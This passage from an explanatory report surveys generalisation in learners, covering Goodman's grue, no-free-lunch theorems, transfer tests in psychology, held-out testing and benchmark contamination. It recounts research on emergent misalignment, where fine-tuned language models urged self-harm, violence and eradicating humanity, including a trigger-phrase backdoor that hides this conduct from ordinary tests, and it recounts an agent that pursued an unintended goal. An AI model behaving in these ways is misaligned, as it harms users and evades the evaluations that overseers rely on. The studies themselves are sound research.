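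Hupkes and colleagues classify tests instead of ranking systems. They reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments and classified each experiment along five axes. The last column of the table below applies the scheme to a network trained from scratch on COGS.

| Axis | Options | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic (has the model learned the intended task?), fairness | Mainly cognitive |
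| Type of generalisation | Compositional, structural, or across tasks, languages or domains; robustness | Compositional |
| Type of shift | Covariate, label, full (both), assumed, multiple | Covariate |
| Source of the shift | Natural, a natural dataset split artificially, partly generated, fully generated | Fully generated |
| Locus of the shift | Between any two stages of pretraining, further training and testing, or several at once | Training and testing |

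This scheme does not rank a new language against a new domain, which is probably wise, since the answer may differ between models. Its main use is to prevent false comparisons. The table shows that a low score on COGS and a low score on reviews of unfamiliar products have little in common except that both are failures of out-of-distribution generalisation. Rohlfs does rank the steps, from new samples through new distributions, domains, tasks and types of data to new "scopes", which require general concepts. The order is plausible for how much rebuilding a network needs, but less so for difficulty, since every model failed on Li and colleagues' hydrogen compounds, which were only a new distribution.

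György and colleagues want to do without grades. They argue that a system for deductive reasoning should be right about every well-formed input, a goal that Dana Angluin formalised in 1988 as *exact learning*. If each mistake counts as one error, the quantity to minimise is

$$L^*(h) = \sup_{x}\ P[\,h(x)\neq y \mid x\,],$$

the model's chance of error on its worst input. They equate this with worst-case out-of-distribution generalisation, because

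$$\sup_{\rho} R_\rho(h) = L^*(h),$$

where $\rho$ ranges over all distributions of inputs and $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. The reason is simple. An average can't exceed the worst case, and a distribution made up entirely of the worst input reaches it. The shopper's rectangle has a risk of 12 per cent in the first orchard, but it wrongly rejects a mango at (0.35, 0.5). An orchard that grew only such mangoes would give it a risk of 100 per cent, so $L^*$ is 1.

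The equation covers only changes in the inputs, but these can include new tasks if the input fully describes the task, much as adding a mango's purpose dealt with pickling. György and colleagues demand exactness in reasoning but not in image recognition, where only the data define the right answer. They support this demand with a proof that, even for simple linear rules over yes-or-no features, a learner that aims at good average performance will miss the exact rule unless someone tailors the learner and the data to the task or supplies an enormous number of examples. They also cite reports from 2025 or earlier of language models failing on easy problems, but accept that newer models often fix the reported problems.

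Exact learning is a very coarse measure of novelty. A model that fails on one input in a billion gets the same score as one that always fails, and Lake and Baroni's participants would also have failed. Exact learning also conflicts with Chollet's scale at the top end. A sorting program that has been proven correct fully meets György and colleagues' criterion, since it will sort any list from any distribution. Chollet uses the same example for a system that does not generalise at all, because neither the program nor its author faces any uncertainty about the next list.

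## What makes a generalisation right or wrong

A programmer can prove that a sorting program is right for every list, because the definition of "sorted" determines the correct output in each case. Two models fit all the shopper's records but disagree about her seventh mango, and nothing comparable determines which model is right.

A simple count shows how common this is. If there are $n$ possible cases and $k$ possible labels, and a learner has seen $m$ of the cases, then $k^{n-m}$ different rules fit everything it has seen. For any unseen case, equal numbers of these rules give each label. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, keeping only remainders after division by 19. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But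 the function

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits the three examples as well, and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly one in nineteen of them gives any particular answer for 0.

Statistical learning theory does not determine which function to choose. It guarantees a small generalisation gap for any small class of functions. The 361 functions of the form $ax+b$ are one such class, and the 361 of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, which include the strange cubic above, are another. The guarantee is the same for both, but a learner that picks the wrong class will fit most larger samples badly.

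### Grue

Nelson Goodman put the problem into everyday words in 1954. Choose some future time $t$. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but for an emerald first examined after $t$, the first predicts green and the second blue. The second rule requires emeralds not examined before $t$ to have been blue all along, so no emerald has to change colour for it to be true.

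The most common reply is that "grue" is defined using a date and "green" is not. Goodman answered with a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and examined before $t$, or green and not examined before $t$. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not examined before $t$ and bleen". Using a date is also not always a defect. British pennies were bronze until 1992 and have mostly been copper-plated steel since, so a collector who had seen only old ones would have been wrong to expect all later ones to be bronze.

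The problem with calling green "simpler" is that simplicity depends on the language of description, just as the sweetness weights depended on the units of measurement.

Frank Jackson's 1975 reply is cleverer. If nobody had examined the examined emeralds, they would still have been green, and so would not have been grue. The sample is therefore biased with respect to grue, much as a survey of people in a hospital is biased with respect to health. This explains well what is odd about the inference, but it assumes that the emeralds would have stayed green if unexamined. A speaker of the other language would assume that they would have stayed grue, and so been blue.

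An appeal to evolution does not justify expecting green rather than grue. Evolution may have equipped people to notice green things and not grue ones, but all of that selection happened before $t$, when creatures expecting grue would have survived just as often. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which each creature computes one function and survives a day only if that function returns the day's number unchanged. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have got those three right, but if the population began with every possible function in equal shares, they do no better than chance on the fourth day.

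Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*, the idea that people should prefer words they have often used in past predictions. This accurately describes what people do, but gives no reason to expect the practice to keep working.

"Green" is surely the right choice, but in each of these replies the preference for it comes from an inductive bias, not from the emeralds observed so far.

### A small no-free-lunch theorem

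The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, all learners have the same average performance on those cases. A version with three cases takes a few lines to prove.

Suppose the shopper has learned from as many mangoes as she likes, and three more remain, each either good or bad. They can turn out in eight ways. Assume that all eight are equally likely, whatever she has seen before. Her learner predicts a label for each mango. Four of the eight labellings agree with its prediction for the first mango and four disagree, so that prediction is wrong with probability 1/2. The same holds for the second and the third. The expected share of errors is therefore

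$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12.$$

Nothing in the proof depends on how the learner reached its predictions, so the result covers every learner. The table shows two of them.

| True labels | Errors if it predicts good, good, good | Errors if it predicts good, bad, bad |
|---|---|---|
| good, good, good | 0 | 2 |
| good, good, bad | 1 | 1 |
| good, bad, good | 1 | 1 |
| good, bad, bad | 2 | 0 |
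| bad, good, good | 1 | 3 |
| bad, good, bad | 2 | 2 |
| bad, bad, good | 2 | 2 |
| bad, bad, bad | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 of 3 | 1.5 of 3 |

Feedback after each prediction does not help. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and finding out each day. There are 128 possible strategies for basing the predictions on earlier days. Each strategy makes no errors in one of the eight possible histories, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

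Engineers often use *cross-validation*, which means choosing the method that does best on data held back from training. Suppose one scientist does this and another chooses the method that does worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, concludes from them that there is no a priori basis for preferring either scientist's hypothesis.

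### Why learners still differ

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject that conclusion. They mainly object to the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, even after 999 soft yellow mangoes in a row have been good, the next one is as likely to be bad as good. The assumption rules out learning from experience, so it is no surprise that it makes all learners equally useless. Wolpert replies that anyone who prefers another distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has not justified his own, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign physical chances to whole learning problems.

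A weaker claim holds without the assumption. No procedure that takes only data as input succeeds on every problem that some other procedure could solve. In one textbook version, for every learner with limited data there is a task on which its expected risk is above 1/4, although another learner would have zero risk on the same task.

But most real algorithms take a second input. An algorithm that finds the rule with the fewest training errors, for example, must be given a set of rules to choose from. If the shopper supplies rectangles, and some rectangle separates good mangoes from bad ones fairly well, then minimising errors provably brings her close to the best rectangle, while maximising them does not. So minimising errors is the better method relative to her assumption that some rectangle works fairly well. She needs support for that assumption, perhaps from what she knows about fruit,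 and that knowledge rests on earlier generalisations with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this could go on for ever, but they think it is closer to how people justify conclusions in practice than a single general assumption that nature is uniform.

This works less well for a general-purpose AI model, which is used on problems that nobody chose a class of rules for. Ebtekar and colleagues show that such a system can't learn all of its bias from earlier problems, even many of them, because the counting argument applies again. Each past problem becomes a single case in one larger problem, and equal numbers of possible continuations lead to each possible next problem.

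They propose a bias towards whatever is *accessible* to the learner. They start from Solomonoff induction, a 1960s method that mixes the predictions of all possible computer programs, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. They let the programs consult all the information the learner already has, such as the contents of the web, so that a short program can call on a long one stored there. If a program has weight $w$, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's loss by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. For a weight of 1/1,024 that is 10 bits, the same as the loss from predicting ten fair coin tosses, however long the data go on. If emeralds turned out to be grue, this ideal learner would predict badly for a while and then adapt. The paper's main theorem is that, apart from a constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information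 about the data that the learner did not have.

This guarantees that no accessible alternative will do much better, but not that the predictions will be accurate, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. No computer can carry out the method in full, and they describe the evidence that current AI systems approximate it as preliminary. The method's answer to Goodman is also close to entrenchment, since "green" is accessible largely because existing languages and libraries are full of it. Ebtekar and colleagues have a better argument against their odd function. A learner could settle on $f(x)=x$ after one example, whereas specifying the odd one requires writing all three examples into the program. This argument does not work against "grue", which anyone can define before seeing any emeralds.

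### Too broad or too narrow

*Overgeneralisation* is extending a rule to cases where it fails, as when a child says "goed". *Undergeneralisation* is failing to extend a rule to cases where it holds. The shopper's rectangle undergeneralises "good" when it excludes a good mango at (0.35, 0.5). The same mistake overgeneralises "bad", so with two labels the choice of term depends on which label is being discussed.

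Both terms need a standard that determines where the rule holds. Ilievski and colleagues say that a model undergeneralises when a change in the input, even an imperceptible one, considerably alters its behaviour. Taken literally, this would mean that a bridge-inspection program undergeneralises when it reacts to a hairline crack. The definition must be limited to changes that *should* make no difference, and the facts, the designer's intention or the user's expectation can each determine which changes those are. These standards may conflict. If a mango-sorting app labels a ripe papaya "good", the label is true of the fruit, but the designer wanted the app to accept only mangoes, and a user who takes it for a general fruit tester will be satisfied.

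Stereotypes show that these three standards are not enough. "Everyone in that group is careless" is normally false, so it is an overgeneralisation by the factual standard. Ilievski and colleagues also include predictions about a person based on statistics about their demographic group. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group have some property, and a model knows nothing else about one member. Predicting the property gives the lowest possible error rate, 30 per cent. Many people would still think it unfair for a bank to decide on loans this way, and their objection would stand even if the bank, the programmer and the customer had all expected such predictions.

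Generic sentences, which have no "all" or "most", raise a different difficulty. People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although only some female mosquitoes of one genus can pass it on, yet they reject "books are paperbacks", although most books may be. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has argued that people accept a generic on the basis of very few cases when the property is dangerous. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is a gross overgeneralisation if it means that all mosquitoes do, but it is true as a warning about the kind. Any error then comes in the operation, when someone concludes that the mosquito on their arm is probably infected.

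This matters for summaries of research, which are full of generics. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for broader conclusions, such as "the drug reduces pain" where the original had "the drug reduced pain in these patients". Even when instructed to be accurate, three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The comparison measures whether a summary stays within its source, not whether it is true. A broader claim may be true if the drug works for everybody, but a reader can't tell that from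 the original study.

Ilievski and colleagues also classify language models' invented facts, or *hallucinations*, as overgeneralisations. This fits well when a model has learned to answer "When was she born?" with a date for famous people, and then supplies a date for someone it has no information about. It fits less well when a model garbles a fact that appeared many times in its training data, because the model has recalled the fact poorly rather than extended a rule too far. The paper also defines hallucination as deviation from the source of the information, which is not the same as falsehood. A model that repeats a common myth from its training data gives a false answer without deviating from its source.

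### Rules and goals that nobody intended

A system can fit its training data perfectly and still learn something its designers did not want. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a network that tells oranges from avocados by colour alone. As long as every orange in training is orange, "round citrus fruit" and "orange-coloured thing" fit the data equally well, just as "green" and "grue" do before time $t$. An unripe orange is green, so only the first description fits it.

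The same can happen with goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to run and jump through video game levels to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they put it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct in every training level, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards. Only the designers' intention makes getting the coin the right generalisation. The program's skill carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not, and a program that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

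### From insecure code to broad misconduct

Language models provide a striking case. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, while the original model gave none.

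In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not change in this way. A model trained on the same insecure code barely changed if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer-security class. The insecure code was identical, so the difference came from the context, which made the assistant look either helpful or malicious. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The broad misconduct then appeared only with the phrase, so an ordinary test without it would have missed the problem.

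Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples that fit "write insecure code" and "act like someone who wants to harm the user" equally well. They had not asked for the second behaviour, but the two often appear together in human writing.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in eight other subject areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced the effect, though a reward carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the broad behaviour draws on something already in the model.

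To find it, they compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a *sparse autoencoder* to break the activity down into 2.1 million features. They strengthened 1,000 of the features that had become more active, one at a time, and kept the ten that affected misconduct most. The strongest, which they call a "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

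Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training error by making bad advice about cars more probable, but that character would also encourage people to rob banks. On this explanation, the bias that favoured the broad generalisation came from earlier training.

They also found that the effect is easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 small steps almost eliminated it, and the same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned. When they mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic feature became more active at 5 per cent bad data, before any misconduct showed up in the tests.

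Several later studies support the idea that the characters are already present in the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened single features in four other models, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and traced such features to web texts about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf removed the relevant part of one model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. But removing the relevant part also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not separate learning that behaviour from generalising it.

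Separating the lesson from its spread seems hard in general. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a suitable scale, the rate of a trained behaviour outside the subject it was trained on rises in a straight line with the rate inside it, and that roughly the same line holds for different families of models. Training for less time reduced the spread mainly by weakening the lesson. For unsafe behaviour, fine-tuning only the later layers kept most of the lesson with less spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) suggests that the spread depends on which character the training alters. A change to the default character, which affects the model everywhere, spreads widely, while a change to a character tied to a particular context tends to stay in that context.

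Other results make the phenomenon look less uniform than the early reports did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a model's apparently instant recovery after a few good examples was largely an effect of answer length. With lengths equalised, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, always outside the subject of training. They express each change as a share of the largest increase possible from the model's starting level. The highest average was 0.565, for a model that had also lost some general ability. The lowest was 0.001, which may be because their method adjusted only part of that network. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues'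 original eight questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

Models with the same rate can therefore behave differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. Domingues and colleagues also consider the explanation open, because researchers have tested the rival accounts on different models and data. The evidence for pre-existing characters seems strong for the models in which researchers have manipulated those characters directly, but it does not yet explain why some models hardly change.

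### What people expect from a few answers

The user's expectation is itself a generalisation. Someone who sees a language model answer a few questions forms a view of what else it can do, and relies on the model accordingly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to another question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

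Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to cause one. A small language model trained on the judgements could predict fairly well when people would change their minds. It put the average probability of a revision at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to an easy question about colour did little to raise people's confidence in a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change their view.

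These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped, but then got an almost identically worded puzzle wrong. It also correctly identified what Hume considered the basis of morality, but misjudged which of two simple scenarios was clearly immoral. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

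Such failures can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user rightly trusts the first with arithmetic alone and gets no wrong answers. The same user reasonably concludes that the second can do single-variable calculus too, and if the questions are evenly divided among the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

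To measure this, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's real answers:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is the person's belief that it will be right. $\alpha$ sets how much it matters to distrust a wrong answer, and corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The scores below are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

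| Model | Relies on it at 50% confidence | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matches people's expectations best when mistakes have minor consequences, but it comes last of the eight models in the study when the consequences are severe, because people become too confident in it. The reversal is small, since all eight scores in the last column lie between 0.379 and 0.392. The small language model predicted the beliefs behind the scores from a single earlier answer, and the participants were judging unnamed, hypothetical systems. Users who have worked with a model for months may expect different things of it, and Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey as people gain experience.

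## How generalisation is tested in people and in machines

Vafa and colleagues' participants formed a view of a language model from a single answer. Researchers use many more cases, but a right answer is evidence of generalisation only if the learner could not have remembered it. Some questions can never provide this evidence. For example, nobody can work out the capital of France from other countries' capitals, so anyone who answers "Paris" is relying on memory. As Ilievski and colleagues point out, testers therefore have to decide in advance whether a task calls for memory or for generalisation.

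### Unfamiliar stimuli

Psychologists mostly control for earlier experience by inventing stimuli that nobody has seen. In a *transfer test*, people learn with one set of stimuli and then respond to new ones, usually without feedback. Thalmann and Schulz describe several examples. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues found that infants as young as seven months could recognise a pattern such as ABA, where the first syllable is repeated at the end, even in syllables they had not heard before. In a 2018 study by Goldwater and colleagues, adults learned that three bars in order of length belonged to one category and three bars out of order to another. They then sorted circles of different brightness by the same rule, a task in which remembering particular bars would not have helped.

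A transfer test can reveal differences that do not appear during training. Vermaercke and colleagues (2014) taught people and rats two ways of sorting stimuli. One followed a rule about a single feature, and the other required combining two features. With enough training, both species learned the two methods equally well. On new stimuli, the rats did about as well with either method, while people did much worse when they had to combine features. Thalmann and Schulz take this as a sign that people rely too heavily on rules.

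Invented stimuli control for memories of particular objects, but not for a lifetime of practice with shapes, sounds and sequences. Goldwater's experiment shows that people can find a rule such as "in order of size" and apply it to new things, which is the operation of generalisation. It does not show that they first formed the idea of order from the bars, because every adult already knows what "in order of size" means.

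### Predictions inside and beyond the trained range

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained 108 students to predict one quantity from another. On each of 200 trials, a student saw a bar showing an amount of "Substance X", set a second bar to the level of arousal it would cause, and then saw the correct level. The scale for the substance ran from 0 to 100, but the training amounts all lay between 30 and 70. Each student learned one of three relationships: a straight line, an exponential curve or an upside-down U. The formula for the U was

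$$y = 210 - \frac{(x-50)^2}{12},$$

so the correct answers in training lay between about 177 and 210. The students then made predictions for 45 new amounts without feedback, 15 of them inside the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

Inside the range, the average error was 3.2 units on a response scale of 250, only slightly more than the 2.4 units at the end of training. The students could have reached that accuracy either by remembering answers or by learning a rule. As in the V-shaped task that Herzog and Goldwater describe, only predictions beyond the range can distinguish these two explanations. Beyond the range, almost all the students continued in the right direction, but their predictions were too low for the straight line and too high for the two curves.

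The averages hid differences between people. Of the 36 students who learned the upside-down U, 29 continued it downwards at both ends, five did so at one end only, and two did so at neither end and kept giving answers from training. Even the 29 did not follow the formula. Where the curve falls close to zero, their average predictions fell only to about 63 at one end and 81 at the other.

The model that fitted best stores pairs of amounts and answers during training, and draws a straight line through stored pairs only when it responds to a new amount. In this model, abstraction happens during what this report calls the operation. The extrapolation test therefore also gives some evidence about the product, because it separates stored answers from a rule, but it cannot show when the rule was formed.

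To control for prior knowledge, DeLosh and colleagues used a made-up substance. Students might still have had ideas about how arousal responds to drugs, so a second experiment with 24 students used a plant hormone and plant height instead, and didn't mention any relationship between the two. The predictions beyond the trained range hardly changed.

In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues found that people's tendency to learn rules or exemplars was associated with their working-memory capacity, but Herzog and Goldwater did not find this association.

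### Analogies with and without a hint

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested transfer between situations that look nothing alike. Participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing to the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

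Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small one. The general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The table shows how many people in three of the experiments proposed the corresponding solution for the tumour.

| What participants had | Share who proposed converging rays |
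|---|---|
| No story | 8% (4 of 50) |
| The story in front of them, with advice to use it | 76% (of 47) |
| Three memorised stories, with a hint that one might help | 92% (11 of 12) |
| The same three stories, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Only the general's story, memorised, no hint | 41% (7 of 17) |
| The same 17 people after a hint | 76% (13 of 17) |

The hint did not specify which story was relevant or how. The groups were small, and the difference between 20 and 41 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the effect of the hint among people who had memorised three stories is too large to be explained that way. Bauernschmidt later repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint made people significantly better at producing the analogous solution.

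To control for earlier experience, Gick and Holyoak measured how often people solved the problem without a story or other help, and used a questionnaire to identify people who already knew the answer, whose data they discarded. They also checked that people without a hint had not forgotten the story. Out of 43 statements in the story, the group with the hint recalled about 32 on average and the group without it about 34.

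Such controls cannot catch all the relevant knowledge that participants already have. One participant in an earlier experiment solved the problem and credited an advertisement about mending light bulbs, in which lasers pass harmlessly through the glass from several angles and fuse the broken filament. He had also noticed the parallel with the general, so it is unclear which analogy came first. Random assignment helps because people with useful knowledge are about as likely to end up in either group.

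Most people who were given no hint evidently had the knowledge they needed and could apply it, but did not notice it was relevant. A single test score would not distinguish them from people who had learned nothing from the story. The operation here has two steps, finding a product that fits the case and then applying it, and the hint removes most of the first step.

Gick and Holyoak later studied the product of generalisation more directly. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), they graded people's descriptions of what the stories had in common by how fully each captured the idea of converging forces. People with better descriptions were more likely to solve the tumour problem, both with and without a hint. This fits the idea that a good general description helps transfer, though people who write better descriptions may also be better at solving problems.

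### Training working memory

Many companies and researchers have hoped that practising one mental task would improve others. Working memory is an obvious candidate for such training because people with better working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests. In n-back, a common working memory exercise, a person watches a stream of items and reports whenever the current one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier.

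*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) is a newer analysis of healthy adults. The table gives trained people's advantage over a control group, in standard deviations. The 2016 figures are the rounded ones given in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*.

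| Later test | 2016 analysis | 2024 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks like the trained one | about 0.8 | 1.14 |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning (2016 also includes reading, arithmetic and verbal ability) | under 0.1 | 0.007 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.8 puts the average trained person ahead of 79 per cent of the control group, and an advantage of 0.18 puts them ahead of 57 per cent. An advantage of 0.007 makes practically no difference. Rodas and colleagues' estimate for reasoning was not significantly different from zero.

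These studies use familiar kinds of test, so they cannot control for experience by using unfamiliar materials. Instead, they compare the same people before and after training, and use a control group to measure how much people improve just from taking a test twice. An untreated control group does nothing between the tests. A treated control group follows a different programme of similar length, so that its members also expect to improve.

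The choice of control group may affect how large the benefit of training appears. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that, in the 2016 analysis, trained adults had an advantage of 0.10 in nonverbal ability over treated controls and 0.20 over untreated ones. Even the 0.10 is doubtful, because the five largest effects behind it came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group, and in four of those the control group's scores had fallen by more than the trained group's had risen. But Rodas and colleagues found an advantage of 0.19 on other working-memory tasks with either kind of control, so they saw too little evidence to insist on treated groups.

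The lack of transfer to reasoning has two possible explanations. People may have learned only tricks for the trained task, or, as Rodas and colleagues suggest, their working memory may have improved, but too little to affect reasoning. Testing the operation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The held-out test set

Engineers have an advantage over psychologists because they can often decide exactly what a program learns from. The standard method is to divide the available examples at random, train the program on one part and measure its errors on the rest, which is called the *held-out test set*. If the shopper puts aside 100 mangoes before forming her rule, the share of them that the rule mislabels is an estimate of its risk.

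Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. For a fixed model, $n$ independent test cases and a probability of failure $\delta$, the measured error lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the risk with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 cases, 4.3 points for 1,000 and 1.4 points for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The inequality holds for any risk, which makes it cautious. If the true risk is 12 per cent, a measurement on 1,000 cases will usually be within about 2 points of it.

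The test cases must be independent of one another. A thousand photographs of the same 50 mangoes are more like 50 cases than 1,000, and the margin for 50 is 19 points. The model must also not depend on the test cases in any way. If both conditions hold, the same formula applies to a rectangle defined by four numbers and to a network with billions of weights. The method is therefore very widely useful, but the score doesn't show how the model works. A held-out test measures the operation, on cases from the same source as the training data.

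High scores on such tests can overstate how well a model generalises. Hupkes and colleagues recall that scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from 60–70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. By 2019, models matched or passed human scores on many language tasks. Other researchers then found that models with excellent scores on random splits often relied on shortcuts or memorised text, and did badly on other subjects, other groups of people or longer sentences.

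### Reused and leaked tests

Suppose a developer submits 1,000 programs to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each program answers at random, and the developer learns only its total score. The best program will probably get about 55 per cent right by luck. The developer can do much better by reversing all the answers of every program that scored below 50 per cent, then taking a majority vote of all 1,000 programs on each question. The programs are now right about 51.3 per cent of the time on average on this test, and the vote is right about 79 per cent of the time. On new questions, the vote would still be right only half the time.

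In this example, the developer got enough information from the scores alone to spoil the test, even though no program learned anything and nobody looked at the answers. Real developers do something milder whenever they keep only the changes that raise a test score. The usual remedy is to make such choices with a separate *validation set* and to use the test set once, at the end. Nobody can enforce this when many developers compete on one public test for years.

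Contamination is more direct, because the test questions get into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems, but 30 per cent of the test problems have leaked and it remembers all their answers. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent. A larger test with the same share of leaked problems would only measure the 72 per cent more precisely.

Even when a model's training data are secret, outsiders can look for signs that it has seen the test material by comparing its scores on benchmarks published before and after its release. According to Ilievski and colleagues, Li and Flanigan found that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on all the benchmarks published before its release and much worse on all those published afterwards. The 2024 study covers models that are now old, but the method still works for new ones. However, people often publish a benchmark because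 the existing ones have become too easy, so later tests may also be harder. A fair comparison needs old and new questions of equal difficulty.

A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, in which a model's solution counts as correct if it passes automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which would lower them. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore come from better programming, better memory of the problems or a better guess at what a faulty check would accept.

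### Changed questions

Testers can also change a question that a model answers correctly. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish *adversarial* tests, which alter features such as wording or context but keep the right answer the same, from *counterfactual* tests, which make a small change that alters the right answer.

A model might be asked, "Ann has nine mangoes and buys four more. How many does she have?" Changing Ann to Dora, or mangoes to papayas, should not change the answer. If the model gets the new version wrong, its answer probably depends on irrelevant details, which is undergeneralisation. Changing "buys four more" to "sells four" should change the answer from 13 to 5. If the model still answers 13, it has missed a difference that matters, which is overgeneralisation.

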